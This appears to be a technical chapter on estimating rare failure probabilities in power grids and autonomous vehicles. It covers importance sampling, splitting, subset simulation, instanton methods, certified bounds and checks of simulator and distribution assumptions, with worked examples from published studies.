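On a power grid, any one of thousands of lines can overload, and the evaluator wants the probability $\mu$ that at least one does. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, use a proposal distribution in which every draw contains an overload. They need a simplified grid in which power inputs and demands follow a joint normal distribution and a linear model gives the flow on each line, so that the probability $P_j$ of each overload $j$ has an exact formula. The sum of these probabilities, the union bound $\bar\mu = \sum_j P_j$, is at least as large as $\mu$ because it counts a state with three overloads three times.

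The method corrects for the double counting:

1. Choose one overload at random, with probability $P_j/\bar\mu$.
2. Draw a state of the grid from the base distribution, on the condition that this overload occurs.
3. Count the overloads in that state, $S(x)$, including the chosen one.
4. Repeat $n$ times and calculate

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\bar\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{S(x_i)}$$

The method can draw a state with three overloads in three ways, so it draws that state three times as often as it should relative to a state with one. Weighting each draw by $1/S$, where $S$ is its number of overloads, corrects this. Suppose that two lines each overload with probability $10^{-6}$, and both at once with probability $4 \times 10^{-7}$. The union bound is $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Of the draws, 60% have one overload and 40% have two, so the average of $1/S$ is $0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8$. Multiplying the union bound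 by this average gives $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, the exact probability that at least one line overloads.

No weight can exceed $\bar\mu$ or fall below $\bar\mu/J$, where $J$ is the number of possible overloads. Owen and colleagues prove that the relative error is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{J + 1/J - 2}{4n}}$$

however rare the overloads are and however they overlap. This is a much stronger guarantee than the driving methods have, and it does not depend on the number of random inputs. In contrast, a competing method that searches in random directions did very badly on test problems with up to 500 inputs. In one case its estimate was less than $10^{-30}$ times a known lower bound.

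The main test used a model of the Polish grid at its winter peak, with 326 random inputs and 5,772 line limits. Each limit applied to the phase difference between a line's two ends, which determines the line's flow in this model. With 10,000 samples, the guarantee allows a relative error of 38%. The reported error was 0.24%, for an overload probability of $3.7 \times 10^{-23}$ under the loosest limit. Monte Carlo testing would need more than $10^{27}$ samples for the same precision.

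Much of that answer was available without sampling, because the true value had to lie between the probability of the most likely single overload, $3.6 \times 10^{-23}$, and the union bound, $4.2 \times 10^{-23}$. Sampling adds more when overloads overlap heavily. On a model of a large part of the European grid, with a tight limit, the two bounds were $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$ and $4.1 \times 10^{-3}$, and the estimate was $2.9 \times 10^{-3}$. With a very loose limit, none of the 10,000 samples had two overloads, so the method returned the union bound with a standard error of zero. That standard error is misleading because, as Owen and colleagues point out, such a sample is still compatible with a small share of double overloads.

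The precision of 0.24% applies only to the model. A probability of $3.7 \times 10^{-23}$ corresponds to a disturbance about 9.8 standard deviations from the mean. If the true standard deviations were 5% larger than assumed, the limit would be 9.4 standard deviations away, and the probability would be nearly 100 times as high. The model also does not include voltage problems, storms or faulty relays. If the grid spent one moment in a billion in a state the model leaves out, and half of those states caused an overload, the true probability would be more than ten trillion times the estimate.

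## Estimating rare failures in stages or from the most likely one

Importance sampling needs a good proposal distribution, and in a long simulation a few importance weights can dominate the estimate. Splitting avoids both problems by reaching a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. Large-deviation methods instead find the most probable failure and estimate the total probability of failure from it, often without sampling.

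### How splitting works

The evaluator chooses a danger measure, a number that rises as a run approaches failure, and sets a series of levels, the last of which is failure itself. A run can't fail without passing every level, so

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_K \mid L_{K-1})$$

where $L_k$ means that the run reaches level $k$ before the scenario ends. Each factor is much larger than the product and therefore easier to estimate:

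1. Start $M$ runs from normal conditions and stop each one when it reaches level 1 or the scenario ends.
2. Save the complete state of every run that reached the level, and drop the others.
3. Copy the saved states at random until there are $M$ runs again. Continue each copy with fresh random numbers until it reaches the next level or the scenario ends.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last level, then multiply together the shares of runs that succeeded at each stage.

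Every copy continues under the base distribution, so the estimate needs no weights. If $p_k$ is the probability of success at stage $k$, the relative error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-p_k}{p_k M}}$$

according to López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, a study of wireless communication networks. Take six levels with probability 0.1 each and 1,000 runs per level. The failure probability is one in a million, the sum is $6 \times 0.9/100 = 0.054$, and the relative error is 23%. Monte Carlo testing would need $1/(10^{-6} \times 0.054)$, or about 18.5 million runs, to do as well, while splitting takes 6,000, most of them only partial.

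The real error is larger because the formula treats the stages as independent, while copies of the same run share the same early history. Spacing the levels farther apart also increases the error, which rises to 39% when the same 6,000 runs are divided among three levels of probability 0.01 each. If the levels are so far apart that no run reaches the next one, the estimate is zero.

The simulator has to be able to either restart from a saved state or replay the run from its random seeds. The search for failures in ACAS X used replay, which requires simulating the beginning of the run again.

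### Splitting on the road

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) uses splitting to estimate how often a simulated car breaks four traffic rules. The car has four seconds to steer round an obstacle on a motorway while two other vehicles move into its path. The only randomness comes from perception errors, which the researchers modelled on those of a real lidar detector. Their algorithm updates the safety score at every time step, so it records exactly when each run crossed a level. It also sets the levels as it goes, by discarding the safest 25 of 250 runs at each stage and replacing them with copies of the others.

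The table gives violations per 10,000 runs. The reference comes from 100,000 Monte Carlo runs.

| Rule | Reference | Monte Carlo, 250 runs | Splitting | Importance sampling (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 91 | 120 | 88 ± 62 | 0.07 |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 20 | 0 | 15 ± 21 | almost 0 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 36 | 0 | 47 ± 34 | almost 0 |
| Don't overtake on the wrong side | 0.48 | 0 | 3.5 ± 18 | 0 |

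Splitting gave the right order of magnitude for three of the four rules, while importance sampling failed on all of them. But the comparison with Monte Carlo testing is uneven because splitting needs many extra runs. Each stage keeps 90% of the runs, so reaching a rate of 20 violations in 10,000 takes about 59 stages and nearly 1,500 partial runs on top of the first 250. Monte Carlo testing with that many runs would probably have done about as well. Splitting's estimates also vary much more than theory predicts. For unnecessary braking, the ideal formula gives a relative error of 16%, but the reported spread is larger than the estimate. For the rarest rule, the estimate is seven times too high.

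Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, studied a rarer event. Two self-driving cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road move into the same gap in the middle lane. One car notices the other when they are close enough, takes about 0.6 seconds to react, and turns back if it predicts a collision within ten seconds. The researchers drew six nested ellipses around each car, the largest twice the size of the smallest. The cars reach a level when their ellipses of that size touch, and contact between the smallest ellipses counts as a collision.

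When the car noticed the other one late, splitting estimated the collision probability at $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ and Monte Carlo testing at $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. When the zone in which it notices the other car was made about 10% larger, the splitting estimate fell to $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ and Monte Carlo testing returned zero. The agreement in the first case is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm the splitting estimate in the second. The 350-fold drop in estimated risk from a 10% design change also suggests that small errors in the model could matter as much as the choice of estimator.

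### How a poor danger measure loses the failures

Splitting works only if the danger measure identifies the runs heading for failure. Suppose that a lorry has stopped far ahead, and that in ten of 1,000 runs the car's perception loses track of it. Each of those ten cars then has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting it. If the danger measure is the distance to the nearest vehicle, the ten cars look no worse than the others, because the lorry is still far off and other traffic is passing alongside. Keeping the closest 10% leaves 100 runs, of which about one has lost track of the lorry. The algorithm has discarded about nine of the ten runs most likely to crash and replaced them with copies of cars in dense traffic. A measure that counted losing track of the lorry as danger would have kept all ten.

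The estimate is still right on average, as with a badly placed proposal distribution, but most repetitions will miss such a crash and come out too low. A failure that arrives without warning, such as a lightning strike that takes out two lines, causes the same problem because it passes all the levels at once, so splitting is better suited to dangers that build up over many steps.

Estimating failures in stages can stall even with a sensible measure. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that their method was sensitive to how many runs they discarded at each stage. For the rule broken least often, discarding too few or too many often led to "extinctions", in which every run had the same score and the algorithm had no basis for choosing which to keep.

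López gives an example of a measure designed to avoid stalling. His network fails if delays stay above a limit for five consecutive seconds. Once delay passes the limit, it no longer indicates how close the network is to failing, so he adds the share of the five seconds that has already passed. In five million time steps, Monte Carlo testing could complete about 4,167 runs, so its smallest possible non-zero estimate was $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. Splitting produced estimates several orders of magnitude lower, though Monte Carlo testing could not confirm them with that many steps.

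An evaluator could also use the saved states to compare two grid controllers. López compared several recovery policies this way, continuing runs from the same near-critical moments under each policy and measuring how often it failed. The comparison is fair only if both controllers would have reached those states, because different controllers may approach failure through different states.

### When chance acts only at the start

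Restarting copies doesn't help if nothing random happens after the restart, because every copy ends the same way. This is the case in many grid studies, where all the uncertainty is in the starting conditions, such as demand and wind speed. Subset simulation applies the same product formula to those conditions. It keeps the most dangerous 10% of a first batch and generates more near them with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each set of conditions is a small random change to the one before. The chain accepts changes at a rate that preserves the base distribution and rejects any that would fall below the current danger level. Each new set of conditions requires a complete simulation, whereas splitting reuses the beginning of a run.

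Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, applied subset simulation to a 9-bus test grid with three conventional generators, two wind farms and three uncertain loads. The simulated short circuit lasts a tenth of a second, during which the generators speed up by different amounts. If that is too long for the conditions at the time, the generators fall out of step. The safety score is the duration of the longest short circuit the grid could have tolerated minus the actual duration.

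| Method | Simulations | Estimated probability | Relative error | Unstable cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation (average of 100 repetitions) | 3,700 | $4.89 \times 10^{-4}$ | 33% | 489 |
| Monte Carlo (average of 100 repetitions) | 3,700 | $4.43 \times 10^{-4}$ | 69% | 1.6 |
| Monte Carlo (one long run) | 100,000 | $4.80 \times 10^{-4}$ | 14% | 48 |

Monte Carlo testing would need about 19,000 simulations to match subset simulation's 33% error, five times as many as subset simulation needs. That error would have been about 17% if the samples at each level had been independent. Samples from a Markov chain are similar to the ones before and after them, so each adds less information.

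Nearly all the unstable cases had unusually low demand at one bus, below 83 megawatts when the average was 100. Raising that load to at least 85 megawatts, for instance by charging batteries, left only one of the 48 unstable cases in the long Monte Carlo run still unstable. Similar changes to the other two loads left 42 and 44 unstable. Monte Carlo testing yields only one or two unstable cases per 3,700 simulations, too few to have identified the responsible load. The probability of instability applies only if this fault occurs, so it isn't a rate per year.

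### From the most probable failure to a probability

An instanton is the most probable set of conditions that produces the failure. Large-deviation theory shows that as a failure becomes rarer, conditions near the instanton account for a growing share of its probability. An evaluator can find the instanton by optimisation, then estimate the failure's total probability from the shape of the nearby boundary between failure and safe operation.

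Suppose that the uncertain conditions $x$, such as the demand at each bus, follow a joint normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance from normal conditions to the failure boundary, in standard deviations, is

$$\beta = \min_{x \text{ on the boundary}} \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The instanton is the point where this minimum occurs. If the boundary were flat, the system would fail whenever the disturbance in the instanton's direction exceeded $\beta$ standard deviations, whatever happened in the other directions. The first estimate is therefore the normal tail probability $\Phi(-\beta)$. For $\beta = 4$ it is $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, or about one in 31,600.

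Real boundaries curve. If the boundary bends back towards normal conditions on either side of the instanton, more combinations cause failure and the estimate is too low. The correction multiplies it by

$$\prod_i (1-\beta\kappa_i)^{-1/2}$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the curvature in each sideways direction, positive if the boundary bends towards normal conditions. With $\beta = 4$ and a curvature of 0.1 in one direction, the factor is $0.6^{-1/2}$, or 1.29, and the probability rises to $4.1 \times 10^{-5}$. With the same curvature in ten directions, the factor is 13. At a curvature of 0.25, the formula gives infinity. The boundary then runs along a line of equally probable conditions, so there is no longer a single most probable failure.

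### The probability of voltage collapse

*Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (April 2026) applies both estimates to the classical kind of collapse, in which demand rises until the grid has no stable operating point. (In the Iberian cascade of 2025, by contrast, the voltage rose until plants tripped.) The paper tests the estimates' accuracy on grids with two and five buses. Its reference values for rare collapses come from importance sampling with a proposal centred on the instanton.

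| Grid | $\beta$ | Reference probability | First estimate | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buses | 4.0 | $3.01 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.73 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.00 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Two buses | 5.0 | $4.03 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.68 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.05 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Five buses | 4.3 | $8.37 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.68 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8.37 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Five buses | 6.3 | $1.64 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.43 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.56 \times 10^{-10}$ |

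For collapses rarer than one in 1,000, the corrected estimate was within 0.4% of the reference on the two-bus grid and within 4.9% on the five-bus grid. The larger discrepancy may come from the reference, since an estimate from 3,000 importance samples typically has an error of 4% or 5%. Each corrected estimate for the five-bus grid took a third of a second, compared with 11 seconds for importance sampling.

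The paper also reports the method's speed, but not its accuracy, on standard grids with 14, 57 and 118 buses, with only five loads varying in each. The largest took about four seconds. For normally distributed conditions, the two formulas are the ones reliability engineers already call FORM and SORM. The new framework also handles mixtures of normal distributions, where its corrected estimates stayed within 7% of the reference.

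A more basic limit is that the method relies on one dominant point. If the optimiser stops at a failure 4.5 standard deviations away and misses one at 4, the first estimate is nine times too low. The importance sampler would not reveal the mistake, because its proposal is centred on the same wrong point. The two-bus grid avoids this problem because its boundary has a known formula. On the five-bus grid, Monte Carlo testing of more common collapses agreed with the corrected estimate to within about 12%, which makes a large missed region unlikely there. But a grid with thousands of buses may have many separate ways to collapse.

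The model is also static, so it can't represent a cascade or a controller that acts a few seconds too late. Like the overload estimates for the Polish grid, the result is sensitive to the assumed standard deviations. At $\beta = 4$, raising them by 10% more than quadruples the first estimate, whereas the curvature correction changed the paper's estimates by only about 10%.

### The seconds after a fault

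The ordinary N-1 check covers the steady state after the loss of a component. A group at the University of Arizona, working with the Israeli grid operator NOGA, has tried to estimate what can go wrong in the seconds before the grid settles. A transmission line has three conductors, called phases, and most faults affect only one. In many systems, protective equipment disconnects only that phase and reconnects it within about a second. This usually has no consequences, but occasionally the disturbance makes generators swing against each other hard enough to overload a distant line or transformer.

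Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies*, described the swings with linear equations:

$$m_i\ddot\theta_i + d_i\dot\theta_i + \sum_j b_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j) = p_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the voltage angle at bus $i$, $m_i$ its inertia, $d_i$ its damping, and $p_i$ the net power fed into it. Each line acts like a spring of stiffness $b_{ij}$. While one phase is open, the model reduces that line's stiffness to two thirds of its normal value. The overload score is the total time that all monitored lines spend above their limits. The researchers estimated the probability of overload by importance sampling, with a proposal distribution that favoured dangerous lines and long faults.

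On a 32-bus model of the Israeli grid, importance sampling with 10,000 weighted samples gave a probability of 0.00042 that a fault causes at least ten seconds of overload in total. Monte Carlo testing with 50,000 samples gave 0.00041. The Monte Carlo estimate is based on only about 20 overloads and has a relative error of about 22%, so the close match is partly luck. Importance sampling reduced the computing time by a factor of five. The thousandfold speedup reported in the paper also includes faster ways of solving the equations.

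The model assumes fixed voltages and treats faults very simply. In *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening*, Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026) added random fluctuations at the two ends of the faulted line and tested a 118-bus grid. The probability of any overload rose from 8% to 24%, and the probability of more than ten seconds of overload rose from about two in a million to two in a thousand. The researchers chose the size of the fluctuations rather than measuring it, and they state that the results don't show that the noisy version is more accurate. Their assumption about noise changed the estimate for more than ten seconds of overload about a thousandfold, far more than any sampling error in these studies.

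The evidence for the lowest probabilities is also weak. Two of the Monte Carlo values, reported for 50,000 samples, are below one in 50,000, but counting failures in that many samples can't produce a nonzero value that small. The paper notes this and adds that its faster running times don't establish equal precision.

In November 2026 the group fitted the line's reduced stiffness and the size of the noise to electromagnetic-transient simulations, which follow all three phases in detail (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids*). On a 240-bus model of the western North American grid, such a simulation takes about half a minute of computing per simulated second. Estimating a probability of one in 1,000 to within 10% would take about 100,000 ten-second runs, or nearly a year of computing.

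The researchers calibrated the simple model on faults at 25 lines, each in 46 operating states. They then tested it on 25 other lines, with the phase open for nearly twice as long. Using one pair of fitted values for the whole grid substantially improved the match with the detailed simulations, and using separate values for each line brought a smaller further improvement. The fitted stiffness was below two thirds, as circuit theory had suggested.

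This improves on assumed values, but the test compared only the average state of the grid shortly after reconnection, not the probability of a long overload, which depends on the tail of the distribution. The fitted noise represents differences between operating states that the simple model can't reproduce, rather than measured randomness in faults. The researchers then applied the model to all 329 lines, most of which they had not compared with detailed simulations. They propose using it to choose which faults to study in detail, and the evidence supports that use better than it supports the exact probabilities.

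### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on how rare the failure is, when chance enters the simulation, and how much the evaluator already knows about the ways of failing. The methods also work well together. For example, an instanton makes a good centre for an importance-sampling proposal, provided that the evaluator has looked for other instantons.

| Method | Use it when | It requires | Main danger |
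|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo testing | The budget allows about 100 expected failures | A simulator and a base distribution | The failure is too rare and the count is zero |
| Importance sampling | A few conditions or moments decide whether the controller fails | A proposal that covers every failure mode | A missed mode or a few very large weights |
| Splitting | Danger builds up gradually and chance acts throughout the run | Restartable runs and a good danger measure | The measure drops the runs most likely to fail |
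| Subset simulation | Chance acts only through the starting conditions | A graded safety score and a full simulation per sample | The chains stay near one kind of failure |
| Instanton methods | The system has tractable equations and one dominant way of failing | A smooth failure boundary and a known distribution of conditions | The optimiser finds the wrong point, or several points matter |

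## Checking the simulator and the estimate

The standard error of an estimate measures how much the estimate would vary if the evaluator repeated the simulations with new random numbers. It leaves out errors that every repetition would share, such as those that arise when the proposal distribution misses a failure mode, the base distribution is wrong, or the simulator behaves differently from the real system. Any of these can make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more while the standard error stays small.

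### A failure mode that the proposal misses

Suppose the earlier controller, which faces one standard normal disturbance and fails above 5, also fails below −4.5. The two failure modes have probabilities of $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3.398 \times 10^{-6}$, so the true failure probability is about $3.68 \times 10^{-6}$. A normal proposal centred at 5 gives an estimate of about $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$, with a relative error of 10% after 570 runs, but the true value is thirteen times higher. This proposal produces a disturbance below −4.5 only about once in $10^{21}$ runs, so extra runs reduce the reported error without correcting the estimate.

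Evaluators often check importance sampling with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all the weights are the same, and falls to 1 if a single weight dominates. For a failure probability, it should be calculated only from the runs that failed, because safe runs add nothing to the estimate. In the example, about 285 of the 570 runs fail and the effective sample size is about 85, which looks adequate. But it would be 85 whether or not the controller fails below −4.5, because no run reaches that region.

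*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a sampler exactly reproduced one of the target distribution's eight separate peaks. The sampler's effective sample size was 99% of the maximum, although it missed 87% of the target's probability. Neural networks that had learned to cover two of the eight peaks had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% of the maximum and missed 78% to 87% of the probability. Xu proves that a sampler gets a perfect score if it exactly matches any part of the target, however small. The experiments did not test controllers, but the same problem applies to controller tests because a proposal can match one failure mode very well and omit the rest.

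A low effective sample size is a useful warning that a few runs dominate the estimate, but its exact value is less trustworthy. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, found that the formula depends on so many approximations that it is hard to defend even as a rough measure of what it is supposed to estimate. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), a study of financial losses, also records the largest share of the total weight held by any one sample.

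### Looking for missed modes

An evaluator who knows about both failure modes can easily fix the problem by drawing half the runs from a normal distribution centred at 5 and half from one centred at −4.5. This gives the right answer to within 10% after about 940 runs.

An evaluator who doesn't know where the failures are can spread the proposal widely. With one disturbance, a normal proposal centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 5 reaches both modes and takes about 3,900 runs. This approach works very badly with many disturbances. If there are ten more that don't affect the controller, a proposal that widens all of them takes 1.3 billion runs, while Monte Carlo testing would take 27 million.

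Another option is to search for dangerous scenarios before building the proposal distribution. *Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization* (Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm that divides the space of scenarios more and more finely where the danger is greatest, then builds a mixture proposal from the pieces. A mixture can still fail if several of its components drift to the same place. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) proposes measuring the effective number of proposals to detect this redundancy.

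Repeating the search from different starting points helps find missed failure modes if each search has a reasonable chance of reaching every mode. If a single search has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a particular mode, 100 independent searches will all miss it 37% of the time, and 500 will all miss it less than 1% of the time. The evaluator can also estimate the chance that another search would find a new mode by counting the modes that only one search found. If 100 searches find six modes, three of them only once, that chance is roughly 3 in 100.

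These checks can give false reassurance. In one of Xu's tests, the first eight searches found four peaks, and extending the run to 32 searches found no others. The list seemed complete, but the target had eight peaks. The searches kept going to the peaks that were easiest to reach. It is therefore better to vary the search method and the safety score as well as the starting point.

Planted faults can test both the search for failures and the estimate of their probability. Someone other than the evaluator modifies a copy of the controller so that it fails in a region whose probability is easy to calculate. If the estimate doesn't rise by the right amount, the method has missed the planted failure. Even if the method finds all 20 of 20 planted failures, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

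A modest amount of random testing is also a good check. The evaluator can count near failures, defined here as disturbances within 2 units of either failure region. In 10,000 random runs, there would be about 14 near failures if the controller failed only above 5, and about 76 if the second mode also exists. This check needs relatively few runs, but it works only if the missed mode has near failures. Counting actual failures avoids that assumption but requires more runs. A million random runs would have an 88% chance of producing two or more failures if both modes exist, and a 3% chance if only the first does.

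### An upper bound from enclosing the failures

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, or Deep-PrAE, is a cautious relative of Deep Importance Sampling, the method that places a peak on each dangerous scenario it finds. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) introduced it. Instead of estimating the failure probability itself, it estimates the probability of a larger region that should contain every failure:

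1. Simulate scenarios spread widely over the space, and label each one safe or failed.
2. Train a neural network to separate the two groups, then move its boundary outward until the region on the dangerous side should contain all the failures.
3. Find the most probable scenarios in that region and centre a peak of the proposal on each.
4. Use importance sampling to estimate the probability of landing in the region.

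The last step needs no simulator, because the neural network classifies each scenario as inside or outside. All the simulation runs go into training the network.

The purpose is to avoid dangerously low estimates that the usual diagnostics don't detect. A later version of the work, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems*, calls its guarantee a "relaxed efficiency certificate". The guarantee limits the chance that the estimate is too low, but the estimate may be far too high.

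The upper bound is valid only if the region contains all the failures. One way to ensure this is to assume that danger only increases with each variable, so a controller that is safe in one scenario is also safe whenever all the disturbances are smaller. In the one-disturbance example, a safe run at 4.6 would rule out failures below 4.6. The bound would then be the probability of exceeding 4.6, which is $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$, about seven times the probability of exceeding 5. But if the controller also fails below −4.5, the assumption is false and the "upper bound" is lower than the true failure probability of $3.68 \times 10^{-6}$.

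The alternative is to shift the network's decision threshold gradually until the region seems large enough. In the slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), Arief, one of the method's developers, notes that the region becomes much too large when there are many variables and that it may be hard to guarantee that it contains every failure. Arief recommends the method when an upper bound is enough, but not when the evaluator needs an accurate rate.

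Deep-PrAE therefore gives a certified upper limit on the failure probability in the simulator, under the assumed base distribution, if the region contains every failure. If an evaluator can't justify that condition, the result is still an estimate but can't be treated as a certified upper limit.

### A guarantee that covers missed modes

The usual 95% interval for importance sampling is only approximate, because it assumes that the sample is large enough for the estimate to vary in a predictable way. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove a bound that holds for any number of runs $N$. Their proposal takes a share $\alpha$ of its draws from a distribution $s$ that favours failures and the rest from the base distribution $p$:

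$$q(x) = \alpha\, s(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x)$$

No weight $p(x)/q(x)$ can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With half the draws from each distribution, the largest possible weight is 2. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the failure probability $\mu$ satisfies

$$\mu \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W$$

where $\bar Z$ is the importance-sampling estimate and $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results.

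The bound holds even if $s$ misses a failure mode completely, because draws from the base distribution can reach every mode. It requires independent runs from a proposal fixed beforehand, so the runs used to train $s$ can't count towards $N$. It is an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on the failure probability in the simulator under the assumed base distribution.

This bound requires many runs when failures are rare. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is at least $8.6/N$, so certifying a failure probability below one in a million takes at least 8.6 million runs. Monte Carlo testing would take 3 million if no run failed. In the one-disturbance example, 570 runs can't bring the bound below 1.5%. If the evaluator could prove that the controller fails only when the disturbance is above 5, the proposal centred at 5 would need no draws from the base distribution. No failure could then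 have a weight above $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, and the same inequality would typically give a bound of about $4.2 \times 10^{-7}$ from 570 runs. Nearly all the apparent efficiency of importance sampling in this example comes from knowing where the failures are.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on failures that were not very rare. For a car with adaptive cruise control that had to brake behind another car, the failure probability was about 0.85%, and the bound approached it faster than one from Monte Carlo testing. For a quadrotor drone, a million runs gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure probability at 99.9999% confidence, compared with 1.43% from Monte Carlo testing and a reference value of 1.37%. The improvement was small, and the tests provide little evidence about how the bound performs on one-in-a-million failures.

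### When the base distribution is wrong

Even a certified bound depends on the assumed base distribution. If the disturbance's standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the probability of exceeding 5 is 9.6 times as high. The table shows the effect of other assumptions.

| Distribution of the disturbance | Probability of exceeding 5 | Relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.9 | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1/21 |
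| Normal, standard deviation 1 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.1 | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.6 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.2 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 54 |
| Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom, standard deviation 1 | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 400 |

Student's t distribution looks much like a normal distribution near the centre but has a heavier tail. Here it has the same standard deviation that the evaluator assumed, so checking the mean and standard deviation would not reveal the heavier tail.

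An evaluator who estimates a standard deviation from $n$ independent measurements can expect a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 10% for 50 measurements and 1% for 5,000. With 5,000, an error of two standard errors in either direction changes the failure probability by a factor of only about 1.7. But successive readings from one sensor are rarely independent, and the evaluator can learn little about the shape of the tail at 5 from ordinary readings, however many there are.

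Reporting a range usually takes no new simulations. The evaluator lists the distributions that the data can't rule out, replaces $p$ in the weights with each one, and recalculates the estimate from the same runs. In the example, the original 570 runs give the probability for a standard deviation of 1.1 with a relative error of about 9%. They can't give a reliable estimate for Student's t, because its tail is so much heavier than the proposal's that the weights have infinite variance. That case needs a new sample from a wider proposal.

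The evaluator should report the lowest and highest results and name the assumption responsible for the difference. It also helps to say how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn the safety claim. The estimate of $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$ is less than a third of a one-in-a-million target, but the claim fails if the standard deviation is more than 5.2% above the assumed value. Ruling that out with 95% confidence would take about 500 independent measurements, even if the distribution is normal.

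### Simulated failures and real ones

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simulator gentler than reality gives false confidence by hiding failures, while one that is harsher or has faults of its own gives false alarms. The paper reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used more than one of four types of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even using several types doesn't establish which differences between simulation and reality change a test's result.

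*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared the results of such tests directly, using a small indoor car and a simulated copy of it. It tested two driving systems, an end-to-end one that used a camera and a modular one that used a depth sensor. It also tried two combinations of real and simulated testing, a real car receiving simulated sensor data and "mixed reality", in which software adds virtual objects to the real car's sensor data. The table gives the number of failures (collisions or departures from the lane) out of the number of runs.

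| Course | Driving system | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | End-to-end | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Easy | Modular | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Hard | End-to-end | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Hard | Modular | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| New room | End-to-end | 3/3 | 0/3 | not run | 3/3 |
| New room | Modular | 0/3 | 0/3 | not run | 0/3 |

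On the easy course, the simulated and real results agreed perfectly. The hard course, in the same room, had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. There the simulation predicted failures for one system that did not happen in reality, and it missed real failures of the other. In the new room, it missed every failure of the end-to-end system.

The samples are small. A difference as large as 4/8 against 0/8 would arise by chance about 8% of the time, though one as large as 0/5 against 5/5 would do so less than 1% of the time. The cause of the modular system's failures is better established. When the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs of the hard course both in reality and in simulation, so perception errors had caused the failures. The simulated car also turned left with a radius 45% too small, but this did not change the result of those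 runs. The most obvious error in a simulator may therefore not be the one that reverses a test's outcome.

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every case. But every run needs a real car, so it can't supply the millions of runs needed to study a rare failure. It is more useful for checking some of the simulated results. Results from a car a few inches wide, moving at walking pace or less, may also not hold for a full-size car.

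### Validating the parts that matter

Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, thought a simulator's accuracy depends on what it is used for. A simulator that is good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. The evaluator should therefore validate the parts that the failure depends on.

To check the simulated sensors, engineers can record a real drive, recreate its scenes in the simulator and compare what the perception software detects in each. They should compare how long errors last as well as how large they are, because a lasting error can cause a crash that brief ones would not.

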